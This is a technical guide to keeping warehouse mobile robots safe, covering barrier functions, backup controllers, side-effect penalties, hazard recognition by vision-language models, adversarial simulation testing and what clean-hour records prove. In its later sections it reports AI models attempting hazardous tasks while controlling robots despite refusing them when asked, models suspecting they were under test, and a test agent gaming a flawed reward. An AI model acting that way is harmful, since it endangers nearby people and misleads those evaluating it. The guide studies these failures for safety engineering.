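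It also matters whether safety or the task comes first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that look after people, describes an earlier method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the task first and reduces side effects only within an allowed loss of performance. Under that method, if the firm allows a 10% loss, trips may take up to 44 seconds, so the planner cannot choose the detour. The paper argues that the software should instead rule out unacceptable actions first, then pursue its objective using those that remain. It also identifies conditions under which a penalty is enough. In the dock example, any penalty above 60 million seconds produces the same choice as the cap of 0.05, if the estimate is correct.

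### Correcting a command as the robot moves

A control barrier function checks the robot's commands many times a second while it drives. The engineer first defines a number, B, for every combination of the robot's position and speed and the positions of people nearby. B must be negative in every unsafe state. The states where B is zero or more form the safe set. The robot may then use only commands that satisfy

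rate of change of B ≥ −α × B

where α is a positive constant. B may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero, so a robot that starts inside the safe set never leaves it. If the planner's command satisfies the condition, it goes through unchanged. If not, the software replaces it with the nearest command that does.

For example, let B be the distance to a person minus 0.7 metres, and let α be 1 per second. The person is standing still and the robot is heading straight for them, so B falls at the robot's speed. The highest permitted speed, in metres per second, is then the distance minus 0.7. If the planner asks for 1.5 metres per second, the command goes through unchanged at a distance of 3 metres. At 1.7 metres the software cuts it to 1 metre per second, and at 0.8 metres it cuts it to 0.1. (This assumes that the robot can change speed at once. A usable function also has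 to allow for braking.)

A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second lowers the permitted speed by the same amount. If someone steps out from behind the racking 2 metres ahead, the permitted speed is 2 − 0.7 − 1.6 = −0.3 metres per second, so the robot should already be backing away. A robot driving forward cannot do that at once, and the guarantee no longer holds. To restore it, the engineer has to assume that someone might step out from behind the racking at any moment, which makes the robot creep over the crossing. If creeping adds more than six seconds, the detour becomes the faster route as well.

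*Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (Farrell, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on three types of mobile robot. The researchers trained neural networks to act as barrier functions, using about ten minutes of driving for each type of robot and thirty minutes of recordings of two pedestrians. Several times a second, the robot predicted the result of each speed and turn it could choose, discarded the unsafe ones, and chose the remaining one that best served its goal.

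In the simpler tests, repeated ten times for each setting, every robot reached its goal without a collision and stayed at least 0.7 metres from obstacles and people. Four robots then collected and delivered imaginary packages at up to 1 metre per second. With two pedestrians walking about, the average path grew by 9%, from 17.9 to 19.5 metres, and the smallest distance was 0.71 metres. The robots lost little speed, so in these tests the protection reduced output far less than halting the whole fleet would have.

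Each robot got everyone's position from a motion-capture system, which few warehouses have. The calculation would leave out any visitor the system did not track. If the robots used their own scanners instead, the method would have the same blind spots as the scanners. The mathematical guarantee also requires an accurate model of how the robot moves, and a wet floor can make that model wrong. In addition, these networks had learned from only two walkers.

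The 0.7-metre clearance is also only half the 1.4-metre separation distance calculated earlier for a robot at this speed, so a scanner set to 1.4 metres would often have stopped these robots. A barrier function is therefore better used to avoid triggering protective stops than to replace them.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can prove very little about a large neural network, so one arrangement, often called the Simplex architecture, pairs it with a short braking program that they can check thoroughly. The network controls the robot as long as the braking program could still bring the robot to a safe state. At each check, a switch calculates whether that will still be true at the next check. If not, the braking program takes over immediately.

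Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and its backup controller can slow it by 2.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 0.45 metres to brake. The switch checks every tenth of a second and the brakes take another tenth to respond, which adds 0.3 metres. The backup therefore has to take over by the time a stationary obstacle is 0.75 metres away. If a wet floor halves the deceleration and the switching distance hasn't been adjusted, the robot will still be moving at about 1.1 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle.

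The switch needs information about where obstacles are, how they might move, how well the robot brakes and which state is safe, but none about the complex controller. A firm can therefore retrain its route planner every week without rechecking the backup, as long as the robot, its load and the floor stay the same. A protective stop triggered by a scanner is the simplest version of this design. A more elaborate backup could steer a haul truck into a lay-by, but it would be harder to check.

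The arrangement has become more important now that large AI models can drive robots directly. *LEASH* (2026) reports that any safety checks in the software connecting these models to robots cover only workspace boundaries, the size of each movement, or collisions. A robot could pass all of these checks and still put a plastic crate on a hot plate. *LEASH* proposes a separate safety layer that works with any model.

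It also describes a system by the robotics company Galbot that nearly reverses the arrangement. One learned model proposes short sequences of movements, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts or corrects them. This substantially improved success rates in simulated tasks. But a large model used as a supervisor is as hard to verify as the model it supervises, and success at tasks is not evidence of safety.

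### Planning around people before they are close

Barrier functions and backup controllers usually react to someone who is already close. A fleet planner can act earlier by predicting where people will walk and moving robots out of their way. *Human Intention Recognition for Human Aware Planning in Integrated Warehouse Systems* (Petković, Hvězda and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulated warehouse where people walked among robots carrying storage racks. The planner gave each worker a route. If a worker strayed from it for four consecutive readings, the software estimated where they were going by checking which possible destinations they were getting closer to. It then rerouted or stopped the robots in the way.

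The paper's introduction reports 91% fewer encounters between people and robots and 28% more deliveries, but these results come from different experiments. The table compares the system with a planner that reacted only when a worker came close enough to make a robot stop.

| | No prediction | Simple prediction | Proposed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker: encounters per minute | 5.40 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
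| One worker: total deliveries | 67.3 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
| Three workers: encounters per minute | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Three workers: total deliveries | 51.5 | 36.1 | 66.6 |

With one worker, encounters fell by 91% but deliveries rose by only 4%. With three workers, deliveries rose by 29% (the introduction gives 28%) but encounters did not change. The paper does not explain why there were so few encounters with three workers even without prediction.

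The simple method assumed that people would keep walking in roughly the same direction. With one worker, it prevented slightly more encounters than the proposed system, but it reduced deliveries by 8%. Most of the safety benefit in that experiment therefore came from reacting early, and the better prediction mainly recovered lost deliveries.

These results may not extend to bystanders. The software had data on where every worker was and where each was meant to go, and Petković and colleagues assumed that workers would carry a screen or wear glasses that guided them. A visiting electrician would have neither a planned route nor a device. The results also come from ten simulated runs of twelve and a half minutes for each set-up, with no real people.

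Robots can also affect people without coming close enough to trigger a stop. Wu, Wang and Hu note that a robot's motion may make demands on a person's balance without contact. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, Haney, Ammons and Choi asked 56 people to load boxes onto a mobile robot in virtual reality. The robot moved at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres per second. In half of the trials people walked straight down an aisle to meet it, and in the other half around the end of a shelf.

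On the straight path, speed did not significantly affect how surprised or afraid people felt. On the curved path, average surprise was about 1.3 out of 6 at the two lower speeds and 1.7 at the highest. Fear at the highest speed averaged 1.3 on the curved path and 1.1 on the straight one. Haney and colleagues think the straight path felt safer because people could see the robot better. They recommend straight approaches where possible and suggest that about 1 metre per second may suit this kind of loading.

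For the loading dock, this is a reason to deal with the blind crossing before slowing the robots everywhere. It is only weak evidence about injuries, because the ratings were low throughout and participants knew that a virtual robot could not hurt them. They were also working with the robot and expecting it, unlike someone walking to the canteen. The experiment found little effect on walking speed, but the virtual room was less than four metres wide, so people had little space to react naturally.

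### Penalising change in general

All the methods described so far require somebody to say which states are harmful. Side-effect penalties are meant to avoid this by discouraging a robot from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. If this worked, a robot might avoid breaking things that nobody had thought to protect.

The idea became prominent in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues that listed side effects among several practical research problems. A standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase in its path because its objective does not mention vases. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) traces the work that followed. All the measures compare the result of the robot's actions with a baseline, which is what would have happened if the robot had done something else or nothing. They differ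 in how they calculate the gap between the two.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how many options the robot has closed off. For each possible state of the surroundings, let reach be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the robot could still bring that state about. Then

penalty = average over all states of max(0, reach from the baseline − reach from the present state)

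The software subtracts this penalty, multiplied by a weight, from the reward for the task. Suppose the robot's model has ten possible states, all easy to reach from the baseline. If the robot smashes a crate of jars, it can no longer reach the four states with intact jars, so the penalty is 0.4, even if nobody listed broken jars as a hazard. If it nudges an empty cart aside, the penalty is close to zero because it can push the cart back.

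Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli developed in a 2020 paper, measures how an action changes the robot's ability to achieve a set of other goals. *Low impact agency* (2023) shows that this measure and relative reachability are cases of one general formula. Relative reachability counts only losses of ability, while attainable utility preservation also counts gains and so discourages a robot from acquiring more control over its surroundings than it needs.

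Much depends on the baseline:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the robot may treat other people's work as damage and try to undo it.
- If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot may undo its own good work. Suppose its task is to pull a crate of jars out of the path of a closing door. Once it has earned the reward, it can lower its penalty by putting the crate back, because the door would have smashed the jars without it.
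- If the baseline is doing nothing for just the next step, the robot has no reason to undo earlier work. But doing nothing can itself be dangerous. A haul truck that does nothing at a bend runs off the road, so running off the road would carry no penalty.

The 2018 paper acknowledges the last problem and suggests a better baseline for vehicles, such as following the road. It also notes that such a baseline is hard to define in a way that works for every task. A baseline is easier to define for a warehouse robot that stands still when it receives no command.

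The main objection is that these penalties also discourage useful change. A welding robot is supposed to join two parts permanently, but the penalty counts against it for doing so. A weight high enough to protect the jars may stop the robot from welding, while one low enough to permit welding may let it break jars to save time. The designer can exempt the weld from the penalty, but this still requires a list of the changes the robot is meant to make. Such a list is much easier to complete than a list of hazards.

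A second objection matters more for bystanders. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out that these measures protect the robot's own future options. An injury to a cleaner counts only if the robot's model distinguishes an injured person from an uninjured one and the difference affects what the robot could do later. A model with variables only for robots, objects and floor locations would miss the injury. The model must also predict the injury. To avoid the accident with the trailing film, it would have to represent the film, the cart and the cleaner, and predict that the film would pull the cart into the cleaner. A side-effect penalty therefore requires a detailed model of the surroundings, even though it removes the need for a list of hazards.

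Such models quickly become unmanageable. The 2018 paper calculated reachability between every pair of states, which is possible in a small grid. Ten robots on a floor with 1,000 positions have about 10³⁰ arrangements, not counting people or stock.

Other researchers have the robot learn from people which changes matter. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) explains that a robot may need this help because it can observe a scratch it has made on a wall without recognising that the scratch is undesirable. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the robot learns how severe side effects are by asking for detailed feedback in the situations where it would learn most, and for quicker feedback elsewhere. This approach is more practical, but it gives up much of the original advantage because the robot again depends on what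 people think to tell it.

Tests of these penalties on real robots appear to be rare. In a related simulation, *OopsieVerse* (2026) measured how often a robot completed household tasks and how often it did so without damaging anything. The results show that the underlying problem remains. NVIDIA's GR00T, a learned model for controlling robots, frequently caused damage even when it succeeded, which a buyer would miss by looking only at success rates.

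### Whether learned models notice hazards nobody mentioned

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and produces text. Its training data contain more about ladders, hot stoves and spilt acid than any assessor could write down, so a robot controlled by such a model might notice hazards missing from the site's list. Recent tests partly support this when someone asks the model about hazards, but give much less support when the model is controlling a robot.

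Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *LogiScope-VQA*, tested 20 models on more than 10,000 questions about pictures and videos, mostly from the surveillance cameras of a logistics company. The best, GPT-5.5, answered 71% correctly. Ten students with no logistics training averaged 73%, and an experienced warehouse safety specialist scored 95%. (The paper's text says that the leading models edged past the students, but its table shows them slightly behind.)

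These averages make the models look better at spotting danger than they are. On whether people were operating equipment properly, GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 80%. On whether staff were following personal safety rules, GPT-5.5 scored 65%, against 64% for the most common answer. It did much better on fire hazards, scoring 82% against 49%. The models were generally weak at picking out small details in wide, cluttered pictures. *SafeSceneReason* (2026), which also uses workplace images and accident reports, found that strong models did well on several perception tasks but struggled to combine several pieces of evidence. Foreseeing many accidents, such as the one with the film and the cart, requires combining evidence in this way.

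A model that identifies a hazard won't necessarily act on it. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) put hazards into simulated kitchens and tested whether each model could identify them, then had the model plan a robot's actions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did as follows.

| Information given to the model | Hazards identified | Hazards corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 52.5% | 33.1% |
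| Pictures and an accurate description of the scene | 92.5% | 60.1% |

Poor vision therefore explains much, but not all, of the failure. Even with the description, the model identified 76.5% of tripping hazards but corrected only 11.8% of them. The team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 100 examples, and the model dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

Newer models are better at controlling robots. *Inspect Robots* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points on handling tasks. It also tested six recent models on unsafe instructions involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. Four of the six usually refused to mutilate the human-shaped doll. None refused any of the other three tasks more than 5% of the time, even though these could endanger other people in the room, for example by starting a fire.

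*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) suggests that models often know a task is harmful but do not use that knowledge while controlling a robot. One model controlling a robot arm attempted the hazardous task in all 15 trials. When researchers showed it the same camera pictures before the first movement and asked whether to go ahead, it declined all 15, and it accepted all 15 harmless tasks. While it controlled the arm, 95% of its 464 steps mentioned grasping and fewer than 1% mentioned the harm. It completed the harmful task only four times, but the other attempts failed because the arm was clumsy, so a better arm would probably have done more damage.

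A separate check for danger before the robot moves is an easy remedy. Fifteen trials are too few to show how reliable this check is, but they are a good reason not to rely on the controlling model as its own safety check.

A safety check made only at the start of a task cannot protect someone who arrives later. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that only 12 of 214 safety refusals came during a task. In 11 of those 12, the warning sign was already visible in the first picture, so the models seem to check once and rarely look again. The most common failure was misidentifying the object. Two models mistook a doll for a white bag or a bag of food.

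Checking more often also has limits. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) found that about five pictures a second worked best for detecting unsafe actions in household videos, because slower rates missed brief hazards and faster ones added noise. At that rate, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 32 centimetres between pictures, compared with 1.6 metres at one picture a second.

The models also misjudge where the robot's body is. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a model that saw a wall filling the picture from the robot's arm camera and still failed to recognise a collision. Others raised false alarms about people standing still outside the robot's path. Stopping for every such alarm would reduce output, and managers might switch the check off.

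A vision-language model could instead identify hazards and leave the movements to an ordinary controller. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026), the model identifies pairs of objects in the scene that should not come together and turns each pair into a region the robot's arm must avoid, such as the space above a laptop. This combines broad knowledge with precise control. But the model receives only one picture, taken before the arm moves, so the regions do not account for anyone who walks in afterwards. The controller also avoids only the hazards the model has identified.

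*SayDo* (2026) tests something closer to unforeseen harm. In each of its eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks, the instruction is harmless and the danger comes from something in the scene, such as a label, a record or a spill the robot has caused. The only safe response is to decline and tell a person. In early versions, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected they were being tested, so the designers placed the hazards within a shift of ordinary work.

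## Testing, and how much a clean test proves

Once engineers have limited a robot and constrained its software, they have to test whether it behaves as they intended. They should start with tests that put nobody at risk, so that a serious flaw shows up in a simulation or with a dummy before it can hurt a person. The tests below are in that order.

| Test | Passes if | Fails if | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
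| Simulation | The moving robot hits no virtual person | It hits one in a way that could happen on the site | Anything missing from the model |
| Deliberate faults | The robot reaches its safe state in time and stays there until someone resets it | It drives on or restarts by itself | Injuries that happen without a fault |
| Dummies and test objects | The robot stops in time for every object in every position | It misses one or stops late | How real people move, and shapes nobody tried |
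| Contact force | Every reading is below the limit for that body part | Any reading is above it | Contact at points nobody measured |
| Stopping distance | The longest stop fits the protective field and the load stays in place | A stop is too long or the load slides | A floor worse than the one in the test |
| Supervised operation with people | There is no contact and no pass closer than an agreed distance | Either happens | Situations that did not arise in the trial |

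Fault injection means testing a robot by deliberately causing faults. The tester sends the robot towards a foam block in an empty aisle and causes one fault at a time, for example by unplugging a scanner, covering its window, delaying its messages, cutting the wireless link or shifting the robot's position on its map by a metre. Safety logic can easily detect a missing signal, but a frozen reading needs its own test because a scanner that keeps repeating its last clear reading may appear to be working. Forty single faults form 780 pairs, so a tester usually has time only for pairs with a common cause, such as a power dip that affects both scanner and radio. All three injuries in the invented aisle happened without a fault, so fault injection would have missed them.

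A leg-sized cylinder standing in front of the robot is an easy test of the protective field, so the tester should also lay a dummy arm on the floor, wrap objects in dark cloth that reflects little laser light, lean a ladder across the aisle and slide a dummy in from the side at walking speed. In many installations, the robot slows to half speed when something enters an outer zone and stops when it enters an inner one. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) describes this arrangement as typical of industry. Each zone needs its own test, because a tester who sees the robot stop may not notice that it failed to slow down first.

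The contact test is for robots light enough to touch people safely. The tester clamps a force sensor in place behind a spring about as stiff as the body part it represents, then lets the robot hit the spring at its highest permitted speed while carrying its heaviest load. Because the sensor can't move away, the test covers the case of a trapped hand, where the ISO formula may allow too high a speed.

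In stopping tests, the robot also has to run at its highest speed with its heaviest load, on the worst floor it will meet. The protective field calculation has to use the longest stopping distance rather than the average, which means 1.4 metres if nine stops take about 1 metre and one takes 1.4.

In supervised operation, an observer with a stop button watches the robots among people doing their normal jobs. Testers should use a dummy, not a person, to check whether a robot stops for someone in its path. People may be more careful while someone is watching them. The observer may also press the button before a flaw becomes visible, so each press should count as a failure unless the log shows that the robot was already stopping.

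### A virtual worker that provokes collisions

A simulation that includes only the intended work will miss accidents caused by people who do something else. Engineers can look for these accidents by having an algorithm vary a virtual worker's movements. The algorithm scores each sequence of movements for danger, with higher scores when a fast-moving robot is close to the worker, and uses the scores to choose what to try next.

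*Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) describes tests on a simulated robot cell with fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain. Three versions of the cell each had a deliberate flaw: a scanner field that was too narrow, a robot whose elbow stuck out into a maintenance bay, and a missing piece of fence. The virtual worker made eight movements in a row, each chosen from 30 options such as turning left while bending forward, which gives about 656 billion possible sequences for 1.6 seconds of activity.

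In ten runs of up to 200 attempts each, random movements exposed the three flaws 3, 3 and 8 times. Two versions of a guided search, which concentrated on movements that had already led towards danger, exposed each flaw 8 to 10 times.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) reported a larger test in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, using six simulated workplaces built by people who had not developed the method. The guided search missed the flaw in one of 60 runs because it settled on a milder collision that already scored well. The random search missed the flaw in seven. One of the flaws was a speed limit that was safe for an empty gripper but not for one holding a heavy workpiece. A contact-force test with an empty gripper would have missed this flaw.

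People also skip steps or do them in the wrong order. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) describes a simulation of a worker who brings parts to a robot arm while a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. Six steps with four possible actions each give 4,096 sequences. Removing the impossible ones, such as putting down a part before picking one up, left 266.

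The algorithm first tried sequences close to the normal routine, then took the riskiest ones and varied the worker's speed and the part's position. With 500 simulation runs, it found an average of 34 dangerous sequences, compared with 26.7 for a random search. With 300 runs, it had no advantage (16.9 against 17.2). Several sequences may expose the same flaw, so these counts do not show how many design mistakes either search would find.

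In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), Huck, Kaiser and colleagues connected a mobile robot's real control software to a simulated car factory. The robot used ceiling cameras to avoid people and, in most set-ups, laser scanners as a backup. They tested three methods of searching for collisions, using three starting positions and three scanner settings, and ran each combination three times with up to 20,000 action sequences per run. The better of two versions of reinforcement learning found more collisions than random search in 24 of 27 comparisons. (The paper calls these configurations, but each method had only nine set-ups, so the comparisons were presumably between individual runs.) In one collision, the virtual worker got through a gap between two scanner fields.

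Reinforcement learning found more collisions than random search, but hardly more kinds of collision. The team distinguished up to nine kinds by features such as speed and direction. The better version of reinforcement learning found more kinds than random search in four of the nine set-ups, the same number in four, and fewer in one.

The other version's reward was flawed because it added up the danger over time. The virtual worker often stepped in front of the robot, triggered a stop, stepped away so that the robot restarted, and did it again. This earned a high score without a collision, much as a robot can earn a high throughput score without keeping people safe. When the team rewarded only the most dangerous moment of each sequence, the behaviour disappeared and computing time fell by 19% to 61%.

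### Newer searches

More recent work uses AI models to make the virtual people behave more realistically. In *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to generate jobs and walking routes for two workers from a map of a simulated warehouse. After each run, the model used the recorded positions of the robot and the workers to revise the routes and bring the workers closer to the robot.

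With this feedback, the robot ran into people more often on all five routes than without it. On one route the collision count rose from 0.7 to 8.0, but on another it rose only from 1.2 to 1.3. The encounters also became less varied on every route, a weakness also found in Huck and colleagues' experiments. A firm that uses a guided search should therefore run a random one as well. It should also repeat the important scenarios, because the robot's behaviour varied across 30 runs of the same scenario.

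Testers can vary obstacles in the same way. For *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues worked with ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots. Their algorithm moved, resized and rotated obstacles to make navigation fail.

| Navigation software | Tests | Reached the goal | Safety stop |
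|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental version A | 429 designed to defeat A | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| Experimental version B | The same 429 | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| Experimental version B | 422 designed to defeat B | 68.3% | 11.1% |

Version B was clearly better than A, but the old tests, which were aimed at A's weaknesses, made B look slightly better than it was. In one layout, B needed no safety stops in the old tests but needed them in 8.3% of the new ones. Rerunning old tests after an update can confirm that old faults have not returned, but a firm also needs to search again for new ones.

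The company used the tool for six months, and all eight engineers who answered a survey rated it effective at finding unknown failures. One wrote that the tool had already shown every failure he had seen. But field tests of the released software in the same period revealed two new types of failure. The simulated obstacles also stood still, so the results are little evidence of safety around people.

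### What the simulator leaves out

The main objection to all this work is that testing in simulation, like training in simulation, covers only the hazards the simulator's builders modelled. Huck and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is too simple can hide real hazards, and that their method can find unsafe situations but cannot guarantee safety. *HRIBench* (2026) states that its simulated tasks for people and robots are not a real-world safety evaluation, because simulated people cannot fully reproduce the variety of human behaviour.

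A test can also miss hazards because of how it models people and defines a collision. In the car-factory study, the virtual worker walked at up to 1.5 metres per second, so it never ran. Huck and colleagues also excluded collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or hit a moving one from behind, because these did not reflect a flaw in the robot. This exclusion makes sense when testing the robot's controller, but an employer might still want to know how often people would trip over a robot that had stopped in a doorway.

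The objection applies more to missing objects and physical effects than to missing combinations. An engineer may have modelled both scanner fields without noticing the gap between them, and a search can find that gap. There are too many pairs of changes for a HAZOP team to discuss, but a computer can try many of them overnight. A firm can therefore add the carts, ladders, film and wet patches that workers mention and let the algorithm combine them. It should also check the model against reality. If the simulated robot stops in 0.8 metres and the real one needs 1.1, the firm has to correct the model before relying on a clean result.

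### Three million clean hours

After the tests, managers often point to the number of hours the robots have run without hurting anyone. Simple statistics show how much such a record proves.

Suppose dangerous events happen independently, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of having none in T hours is e^(−rT). If the rate is 3/T, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. After T clean hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about

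3 ÷ T

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that this means a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of happening if the true rate were above the bound. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound.

To show that dangerous events happen less than once per million hours, a firm needs 3 million hours without one. A hundred robots that each run 6,000 hours a year would take five years to collect them. One dangerous event raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly eight years, and a second raises it to about 6.3 million. One per million hours is also the upper limit for performance level d, which helps explain why engineers calculate performance levels from component data instead of waiting for failures.

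If a fleet runs for a year without a dangerous event, the upper bound on its underlying rate is three such events a year, whatever the size of the fleet. After such a year, a firm with a hundred robots can be more confident about each robot than a firm with ten, but it also has more robots that could hurt someone.

### Hours that count for little

The calculation assumes that the robots and the site stay the same. If a firm changes the software every three months, its hundred robots run for a total of only 150,000 hours on each version. The bound is then one event per 50,000 hours, which is twenty times too high. More years of operation won't lower it if the firm keeps changing the software that often.

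Some of the old evidence still applies after a software update. If the firm changes only the route planner, earlier hours still show how well the scanners and brakes work. They are less useful for estimating how often robots meet people, because the new routes may pass busier places, such as the canteen. A new layout can have the same effect even if the software stays the same.

Unusual situations can also be too rare to affect the record. If robots have run 6,000 clean hours, but only 60 of those were on wet floors, the upper bound on the event rate is one per 2,000 hours overall and one per 20 hours on wet floors. A job done one day a year has only about a 12% chance of falling within a six-week trial. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the reliability of machine-learning components, therefore uses a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

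Even ordinary hours of testing may repeat the same conditions. Driving the same pallet down the same empty aisle 10,000 times is closer to one test than to 10,000. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied test runs that are not independent and found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the software will eventually become less confident as good results accumulate. In some cases, a clean record even gave less confidence than one with a few failures. One plausible explanation is that a very long clean record can be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same conditions.

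Detailed records help when something goes wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends using information about which kinds of failure occurred. If there were two failures and each could have been either of two kinds, a cautious assessor has to consider every combination and use the one that gives the least confidence. A log entry such as "stopped late, wet floor, full load" is therefore more useful than "fault".

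### Ways to need fewer hours

Few firms can wait five years, but supporters of testing say they don't have to, because a firm can combine clean hours with what it already knows from analysing the design. In one method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes a limited statement of confidence, and the calculation then uses the least favourable assumption consistent with it.

Suppose the analysis makes an assessor 90% confident that the rate is at most one per 10 million hours. The least favourable assumption is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly that and a 10% chance that it is just above the target of one per million. The odds that the robots meet the target start at 9 to 1, and after T clean hours they are

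9 × e^(0.0000009 × T)

The assessor reaches 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, after about 830,000 hours, which the hundred robots collect in less than 17 months. (This 95% is a degree of belief, unlike the one in the 3/T calculation, so the comparison is rough.) An assessor who starts only 50% confident needs about 3.3 million hours and saves no testing time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that strong confidence before testing could make testing autonomous vehicles feasible. But if the analysis overlooked a hazard, the starting confidence of 90% is too high, and the firm will stop testing too soon.

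A second way is to test the simple components that safety depends on. Triggering a protective stop every two minutes gives 3,000 stops in 100 hours. If none fails, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of one failure in 1,000 stops. If each robot has to stop for a person once every 100 hours, this means at most one failed stop per 100,000 hours. Showing that by ordinary driving would take 300,000 clean hours. The weak points are the estimate of how often people get in the way and the assumption that people resemble the test dummy.

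Testers can also create rare situations on purpose. By putting a dummy arm on the floor, a tester can learn within a minute how the robot responds to one, which years of driving along an empty aisle might not reveal. With a bucket of water, a cart and some loose film, a tester could have reproduced all three accidents in the invented aisle in one morning. But testers can only create situations that somebody has thought of, so this approach doesn't address the unknown unsafe situations described in ISO 21448.

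### An acceptance decision

A hypothetical warehouse has bought twelve autonomous mobile robots, which carry up to 600 kilograms at 1.5 metres per second. They will run 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, in aisles shared with pickers, cleaners and contractors. The safety officer has to decide whether they can start on Monday. She wrote down the pass marks before the tests so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results.

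| Test | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 20,000 runs | 11 collisions, all in a gap between two protective fields | The integrator closes the gap, and a fresh search finds no collisions |
| 40 deliberate faults | In 2 cases, the robot restarted by itself when the wireless link returned | The integrator makes every restart manual, and all 40 pass |
| 60 positions of test objects | The robot drove over a dummy arm on the floor | Unsolved, because the scanner cannot detect the arm |
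| Contact force | No test, because the robots are too heavy for safe contact | Safety depends on keeping a distance |
| Stopping on a dry floor | Needs a field of 3.27 m and has 3.4 m | Pass |
| Stopping on a wet floor | Needs a field of 5.62 m and has 3.4 m | Unsolved |
| Six-week supervised trial | 6,912 robot hours without contact | Pass |

The two field lengths come from the separation formula, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and allowances of 0.3 metres. With a full load, the robots brake in 1 second on dry concrete and 2 seconds on wet concrete.

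A six-week trial without contact does not rule out 25 contacts a year. The officer calculates an upper bound of one contact per 2,304 hours from the trial, and the robots will run 57,600 hours a year. The warehouse manager argues that the trial should settle the matter, but nobody checked the racking bolts during those six weeks.

She therefore gives more weight to the other evidence. The scanner's stop function meets level d, which allows the fleet about one dangerous hardware failure in 17 years. The robots also detected every standing, crouching and moving dummy and stopped in time on a dry floor. These results support running them in dry aisles where nobody is working at floor level.

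The manager offers to program the robots to drive at 0.9 metres per second at night, when the cleaners scrub the floors. This would reduce the required field on a wet floor to 3.26 metres, which fits. The officer refuses because the limit would be in the task software. She would accept the same limit if a safety function enforced it, but the integrator needs a month to install one.

She approves the robots for Monday on two conditions. Before anyone scrubs or works at floor level in an aisle, staff must clear the robots from it and close both ends with barriers that the scanners can detect. The barriers must stay up until the work is finished and the floor is dry.

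The approval covers only the software version, layout and maximum load used in the tests. If any of these changes, the robots must not run until the integrator repeats the tests that the change could affect. The officer also records the figure of 25 contacts a year beside the result of the six-week trial, so that nobody later cites that result as proof that the robots are safe.

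## Keeping the site safe after start-up

The safety officer's approval for the twelve robots covers one software version, one layout and one maximum load, and all three will probably change within months. A customer orders a new product, the integrator sends an update, or workers move the racking to make room for another packing line. Any of these changes can create a hazard that did not exist when the officer signed the approval.

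Small changes add up. Suppose the warehouse makes four changes a month, and each has a 2% chance of weakening a protection without anyone noticing. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁸, or about 62%. (Both inputs are invented.)

Other changes happen without the firm deciding on them. Experienced pickers leave, and those who stay start squeezing past moving robots because the robots have always stopped so far. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) quotes an older analysis of industrial accidents, which found that many people become complacent after long exposure to a danger that has not yet hurt them.

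### Which changes reopen the risk assessment

A shift manager needs a rule that takes a minute to apply. One workable rule is to reopen the assessment if a change could put a robot or a person somewhere new, alter how a robot moves or stops, or make an entry on the assumption list false. The manager also reopens it when unsure whether the change could do any of these. Usually the assessor has to redo only the part that the change affects.

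| Change | What may no longer be true | Check before the robots run |
|---|---|---|
| New route | Few people cross, and they can see the robot coming | Walk the route at the busiest time and count people |
| New route-planning software | Robots meet people where the assessor expected | Repeat the old simulation tests, run a new search and compare the routes |
| New safety software or settings | The robot stops in time | Repeat the fault, test-object and stopping tests |
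| New goods or packaging | The load is stable, narrow and harmless if it bursts | Repeat the guide-word questions and a stop with a full load |
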